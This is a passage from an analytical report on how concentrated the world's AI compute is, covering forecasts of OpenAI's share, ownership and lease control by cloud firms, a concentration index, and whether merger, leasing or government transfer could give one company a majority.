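One accurate year can't distinguish between forecasts that end up far apart. Start with OpenAI's 5.8% at the end of 2024, and let its share grow either 1.3-fold or 1.5-fold a year:

| Growth of the share | End of 2025 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold a year | 7.5% | 12.7% |
| 1.5-fold a year | 8.7% | 19.6% |

Both figures for 2025 are well inside the 6% to 11% range that the measurements allow. For 2027, one forecast is below the 15% to 20% range and the other is near the top of it. The 2025 result also tested a forecast made only nine months ahead, which could be based on announced budgets, unlike the forecast for 2027.

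How much the leader needs to grow depends on how much everyone else's compute grows. The next table starts from OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e and the world's 20 million at the end of 2025, and shows the growth OpenAI would need to reach 15% to 20% of compute sold two years later.

| World growth per year | World, end of 2027 (million H100e) | Leader needs (million H100e) | Leader's growth per year |
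|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25-fold, as Dean forecast | about 100 | 15–20 | 2.9- to 3.4-fold |
| 2.6-fold, the rate to mid-2026 | about 135 | 20–27 | 3.4- to 3.9-fold |
| 3-fold, the rate in 2025 | about 180 | 27–36 | 3.9- to 4.5-fold |

The middle row looks most likely. Continuing Epoch AI's trend in quarterly sales to the end of 2027 also gives a total of about 135 million H100e. A longer lull between chip generations would make the total smaller.

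OpenAI is on course to have about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2026. This is close to what Dean expected. The supplement forecasts that the leader will average 5.3 million between April 2026 and March 2027, and 7 million in the first quarter of 2027. But the rest of the world has bought more chips than Dean expected, so total sales are on course for about 52 million H100e instead of 40 million. OpenAI would then have about 12% of compute sold, compared with roughly 15% in the forecast.

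From there, OpenAI would need another 14 to 21 million H100e to reach a share of 15% to 20% by the end of 2027, or 17% to 25% of all AI compute sold that year. Its growth equaled about 10% of sales in 2025 and will probably equal about 14% in 2026. If that figure rose another four points to 18% in 2027, OpenAI's share would be just over 15%. A 20% share would require the figure to rise to 25%, a much bigger jump than in either of the previous two years.

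OpenAI's own plans imply a similar or slightly lower share. Reaching 12 GW at the end of 2027 would mean adding about 6.5 GW during the year. OpenAI would then have 14 million H100e if the new chips were as efficient as Blackwells, or about 22 million if they were twice as efficient, which is 10% to 16% of 135 million.

The same amounts would be 13% to 20% of running compute, because only about 108 million H100e would be in operation with a one-quarter lag. Whether the forecast is right could therefore depend on whether the denominator includes chips still waiting for installation. Under the definition closest to Dean's, OpenAI could reach 15% but looks unlikely to reach 20%. However, Anthropic's compute spending has been growing faster than OpenAI's, and if Anthropic overtakes OpenAI, the leader's share could be higher than OpenAI's figures suggest.

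### Numbers from other forecasts

AI 2027 forecast a Chinese data-centre zone with 10% of the world's AI compute in 2026, but nothing like it seems to exist. Epoch AI's estimate of China's share implies that the zone would need practically every AI chip in the country. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. That is probably around 80,000 H100e, or less than 0.5% of the world total.

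Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of a 1 GW training cluster in 2026 has held up better. Epoch AI's figures put Colossus 2 at about 1.1 million H100e in 2026, which would draw around 0.9 GW if all of its chips were as efficient as Blackwells. This doesn't establish that anyone has used a cluster of that size for a single training run, and the forecast is about the size of a site, not a developer's share.

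The Europe 2031 scenario starts with AI data centres drawing about 30 GW worldwide at the beginning of 2026. The chips then running needed roughly 17 GW of IT power, or about 23 GW with cooling and other building loads. Adding the chips that owners had bought but not yet installed brings the total to almost 29 GW. The scenario's starting point is therefore reasonable for compute sold but high for compute in operation. It is too early to check the scenario's forecasts for 2031 or Dylan Patel's for 2028.

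## Whether any firm is near majority control

No company has owned or used close to half of the world's AI compute in any year with usable data. Google, the largest owner, had about a quarter of all AI compute sold by the end of 2025. The largest developer was using 11% or 12% of the compute running at that time, and will probably be using about 15% at the end of 2026.

OpenAI does come near half on one measure, its share of signed contracts for AI computing. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) lists OpenAI as the buyer in $730.4 billion of these contracts, or 47%, and Anthropic in $671.5 billion, or 43%. But most of this capacity doesn't exist yet, and Google and Meta don't need such contracts for the chips they buy and run themselves, so the 47% can't be compared with a share of running compute.

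### Google before 2023

If any company ever had a majority, it was probably Google, which had used its own TPUs for years before ChatGPT led other companies to buy AI chips in bulk. No sound estimate shows whether it did. Epoch AI tracks TPUs only from 2023, so we can't calculate Google's share from its world total for the end of 2022.

The earliest usable figures are for mid-2024. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia had sold the equivalent of roughly 3 million H100s since the start of 2022. Voronoi lists the resulting holdings as 1.24 million H100e for Google, 660,000 for Microsoft, 400,000 for Meta and 290,000 for Amazon. It describes 320,000 of Google's total as TPUs, but those are probably the Nvidia chips, because The Decoder reports that Epoch AI put the TPUs at 600,000 or more. That leaves about 920,000 H100e of TPUs:

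1.24 million ÷ (3 million + 0.92 million) ≈ 32%

This figure is probably somewhat too high because it leaves out every other chipmaker. Dean put Google's share at the end of 2024 at 21%. So Google may have had a larger share a few years ago than it has now, but the highest share supported by any evidence is about a third.

### Four kinds of control

A company can own chips, hold them on a long lease, move them from customers to its own research, or cut off a tenant who depends on them. The table gives rough figures for each at the end of 2025. The ownership column shows shares of compute sold, and the other columns show shares of running compute with a one-quarter lag.

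| Company | Owns | Leases from others | Most it could use for its own AI research | Rents out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 25% | little | about 21% | about 7% |
| Microsoft | 16–17% | up to 4% | up to 19% | unknown, but a lot |
| OpenAI | almost none | about 11% | about 11% | none |
| Anthropic | almost none | about 7% | about 7% | none |

Google's 21% share counts all the compute it had running, about 3.42 million H100e. Google DeepMind used about 1.58 million of that. Google could have more than doubled its AI lab's compute without buying more chips, but only by taking about 1.1 million H100e from outside customers and 0.7 million from search, advertising and its other products.

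Taking chips away from its customers would be very expensive for Google. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and Sean reports that it must pay the difference if it spends less. Google would be giving up revenue that it can already count on. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that in 2026 Google rented chips from SpaceX instead, on a contract that either side can end with 90 days' notice after December 31. Apparently Google would rather pay a high price for more chips than take them from its customers.

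OpenAI controls its compute through leases, and outsiders can't tell how secure they are. The largest are a $250 billion commitment to Microsoft's cloud and one of about $300 billion to Oracle. OpenAI has no public filing, and AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of the value of its contracts. OpenAI can still decide what to run on the chips it rents. About half of its compute served users in 2025, so moving that half to research would have doubled its research compute without changing its 11% share of the world total.

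Anthropic's terms are public. Besides the Google contract, the company has promised Amazon at least $110 billion through April 2036 and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion through June 2033. It can leave any of the three if the supplier fails to fix a serious breach, and it can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. These terms mostly tie Anthropic to its suppliers and give less assurance that the suppliers will always put Anthropic first. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs".

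SpaceX has the clearest publicly known right to cut off a tenant. It can end its two agreements with Anthropic on 90 days' notice, which Cape Fear Advisors calculates could first take effect in early April 2027 for one and at the end of May 2027 for the other. According to sensemaker's blog post *Anthropic's compute week*, Elon Musk has also said that SpaceX may "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. The passage on the original agreements that Willison (2026) quotes from SpaceX's prospectus has no such condition, so it's unclear whether this is a contractual right or just a public statement.

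Losing SpaceX's chips would hurt Anthropic because it relies heavily on short-term compute. This is one reason for Anthropic Direct, its plan to lease chips in data centres dedicated to its use. Under the plan, it owes $125.2 billion in rent over five years.

Microsoft owns a lot of chips, and OpenAI depends on many of them, but no public document shows when Microsoft could take them back. Microsoft also has not disclosed how many chips its own model developers use. The 19% in the table is the share those developers would have if Microsoft gave them every chip it owns or rents, which would mean abandoning its cloud business.

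The cloud companies also own parts of the labs, but in Anthropic's case this gives them few votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), strategic business partners hold most of a class of shares without ordinary voting rights. A company that the founders set up will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust will choose most of the board. The partners' influence comes from money instead. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, and that Amazon's stake can't exceed 12%.

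A lab and its main supplier would not hold a majority even if they were counted as one company. Google's running chips plus all of Anthropic's compute would have been at most 4.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 29% of the world total. Microsoft and OpenAI would have had at most 4.2 million, or 27%. Both figures count some chips twice, because the labs rent from these same suppliers.

### Five owners and one chipmaker

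The five largest owners had 71% of the compute sold, but no single person can decide what all five do with their chips. Google, Microsoft and Amazon compete for the same cloud customers, and Google and Meta develop models that compete with those of labs renting from the cloud companies.

Together, the largest cloud companies still have a lot of power over customers who need to rent compute. In Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), the technology analyst Carmi Levy says they influence "pricing, terms, and availability" when customers have no alternative. A start-up that all of them turn down has to rely on smaller cloud companies, which have less than a fifth of the world's compute.

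Nvidia's 65% share of sales gives it power over new chips, and compute is growing so fast that most of next year's stock is still unsold. If the stock grows 2.6-fold in a year, about 62% of the year-end total is new. If Nvidia makes 65% of that, it will have decided who gets around 40% of the world's compute within a year, and at what price. No owner or developer can allocate that much. But once Nvidia has sold a chip, the owner decides what to run on it, so Nvidia can't use it to train a model. Its biggest customers can also switch some of their spending to chips of their own design.

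### A concentration index

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of every company's squared percentage share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal companies score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring gives the largest companies the most weight. For owners at the end of 2025, Network World lists holdings for the five hyperscalers, based on Epoch AI's data. Dividing these by 20 million H100e, and adding CoreWeave and xAI, gives:

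| Owner | Share of compute sold (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25.0 | 625 |
| Microsoft | 17.3 | 298 |
| Amazon | 12.5 | 156 |
| Meta | 11.3 | 127 |
| Oracle | 5.3 | 28 |
| CoreWeave | 4.3 | 18 |
| xAI | 2.8 | 8 |
| Total | 78.3 | about 1,260 |

The other 22% of compute adds little to the index. If a single company owned all the chips in Chinese hands, including smuggled ones, and three companies the size of CoreWeave owned the rest of that 22%, the index would be about 1,400. Using the slightly lower purchase-based estimates for Microsoft and Amazon would reduce the total in the table to about 1,200.

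Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. The index for ownership of AI compute is well below that, at about the level of a market with seven or eight equal companies. A company with half the market would add 2,500 to the index by itself, so any score below 2,500 rules out a majority.

The index for users is lower and less certain. The five developers that Epoch AI studied had 10.9%, 9.9%, 7.4%, 6.2% and 3.8% of running compute, which contributes about 330 to the index. Nobody has identified the users of the other 62%. If none of them used more compute than SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, they would add at most 240. Counting all the compute that Google and Meta run for themselves, including for advertising and recommendations, raises the five companies' contribution to about 530.

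These figures depend heavily on what counts as the market. Among the five developers alone, OpenAI has 28% and the index is about 2,200, which is highly concentrated. The five-developer figure is more useful for judging who will build the most advanced models, and the lower figure for judging whether a hospital or university can get chips at all. The index also assumes that companies are independent, which is doubtful because Google supplies and funds Anthropic while competing with it.

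### How long one developer would need

A developer's share grows only as fast as its compute outgrows the world's. If its compute grows r times as fast as the world's each year, the time to reach half is:

years = ln(50% ÷ starting share) ÷ ln(r)

A firm with 11% of world AI compute would reach 50% in about 5.3 years if its share grew by a factor of r = 4/3 each year (ln(0.5 ÷ 0.11) ÷ ln(4/3) = 1.51 ÷ 0.288). The table starts from OpenAI's share at the end of 2025.

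| OpenAI's growth relative to the world's | Example | Years to reach half | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | Triples each year while the world grows 2.6-fold | 10.6 | mid-2036 |
| 1.33 | Quadruples while the world triples | 5.3 | spring 2031 |
| 1.41 | OpenAI's lead in growth in 2025 | 4.4 | spring 2030 |
| 1.5 | Grows 4.5-fold while the world triples | 3.7 | autumn 2029 |

Spending growth doesn't show which row is realistic. If the two labs' compute grew as fast as their spending has, by You's estimate, while the world's grew 2.6-fold a year, OpenAI would be in the slowest row, and Anthropic would reach half of world compute in about 4.4 years despite starting from 7.4%. Compute can grow faster than spending when chips get cheaper, but chip rental prices rose in 2026.

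All of these dates are probably too early, because a developer's share becomes much harder to raise as it approaches 50%. If the world's compute triples in the final year, a developer must take about 56% of all the new compute to raise its share from 37.5% to 50%. OpenAI got about 12% of the new compute in 2025. If the world's compute grows only 1.5-fold in the final year, the developer must take 75%.

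Two labs could reach a combined majority much sooner than one lab could alone. If each starts with 10% of the world's compute and grows a third faster than the world total, each will have 25% after about 3.2 years, giving them half between them. They can keep growing at this rate for another 2.4 years, until each has exactly half and no one else has any. Neither has a majority even then, and one can pass 50% only if the other falls behind. Dylan Patel's forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic will have most of the world's usable compute by late 2028 is therefore compatible with no company having a majority.

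### Merger, leasing and government transfer

A company could reach half of the world's AI compute sooner by taking over existing compute. Mergers are the most obvious way, and a financial crash could make them easier. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant companies could absorb their rivals in a bust, as happened with the railroads, unless regulators act first. In October 2026, Musk predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among the 200 or more small AI cloud companies because lenders had stopped funding them.

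However, the small cloud companies don't have enough chips to give any buyer a majority. If Google bought CoreWeave and all the unidentified owners outside China, it would have about 42% of the world's compute. Google and Microsoft together would also have about 42%. Google would have to merge with two of the other three largest owners to have more than half. A merger of all five leading developers, excluding their parent companies' other chips, would have had only about 38% of running compute at the end of 2025.

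Competition law is a serious obstacle to mergers on this scale. Under the 2023 guidelines, US agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it gives the combined company more than 30% of a market and raises the index by more than 100 points. Combining two companies raises the index by twice the product of their shares:

Google and Microsoft: 2 × 25 × 17.3 ≈ 860 points

Even buying Oracle would give Google a share of just over 30% and add about 260 points. The companies could argue that ownership of AI chips isn't the right market, since Meta, for instance, has rented out few of its chips, or try to rebut the presumption in court. But regulators would almost certainly notice a merger of three of the world's largest companies.

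Leasing is quicker and has already moved compute between competitors. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1, it gained compute equal to about 2% of what was running at the end of 2025. A developer with 11% of the world's compute would need to lease another 39% to reach half, almost as much as Google and Microsoft own together.

The owners have good reasons to refuse. A cloud company that depends on one tenant is in trouble if that tenant stops paying or demands a lower price. All of Oracle's roughly $300 billion in contracts on AIStockWire's list comes from OpenAI, and one customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. Amazon has spread its risk a little more, with $248 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Nvidia would also have less power over prices if one buyer controlled most of the demand. Its recent growth has come increasingly from customers other than the hyperscalers.

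A high enough price could overcome some of this reluctance. Dylan Patel told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that SpaceX and Meta are building data centres before they have customers for them, so that they can later either use the chips themselves or rent them out at two or more times the usual price. Most other cloud companies need a signed tenant before lenders will fund construction, which favours tenants with a lot of money. But there are at least two such tenants, and each has a strong reason to outbid the other to stop it from getting a majority.

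Antitrust law could also limit leases that shut out competitors. In *Tampa Electric v. Nashville Coal* (1961), the US Supreme Court held that an exclusive contract is illegal only if it closes off competition in a substantial share of the market. It allowed a 20-year exclusive coal contract because the contract affected less than 1% of the relevant supply. An exclusive lease on one data centre would probably pass that test, but exclusive leases on a third of the world's AI compute would be much harder to defend. A developer might be safe, however, if it rented many chips from many owners without forbidding them to serve anyone else.

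A government could transfer more compute to a company in a few weeks than any company could buy in a year. AI 2027 describes a White House plan to do this, raising the leading lab's share of world compute from 20% to 50%. At the end of 2025, giving OpenAI all the compute of the other four leading developers would still have left it well short of half. The US government would also have had to take chips from cloud customers, or from Google's and Meta's other businesses. Enough chips were within its reach, because five American companies owned 71% of the world's compute.

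The legal basis for such an order is doubtful. The Defense Production Act lets a president give defence orders priority and direct the supply of materials and services, but transferring one company's data centres to its competitor would go well beyond those powers. When President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) that he had no authority to do it without Congress. Congress could pass a new law, or the companies could agree to a deal under pressure, as they do in one of AI 2027's endings. In either case, the suppliers' wish for several customers would matter little, and the government that enforces competition law would be arranging the transfer.
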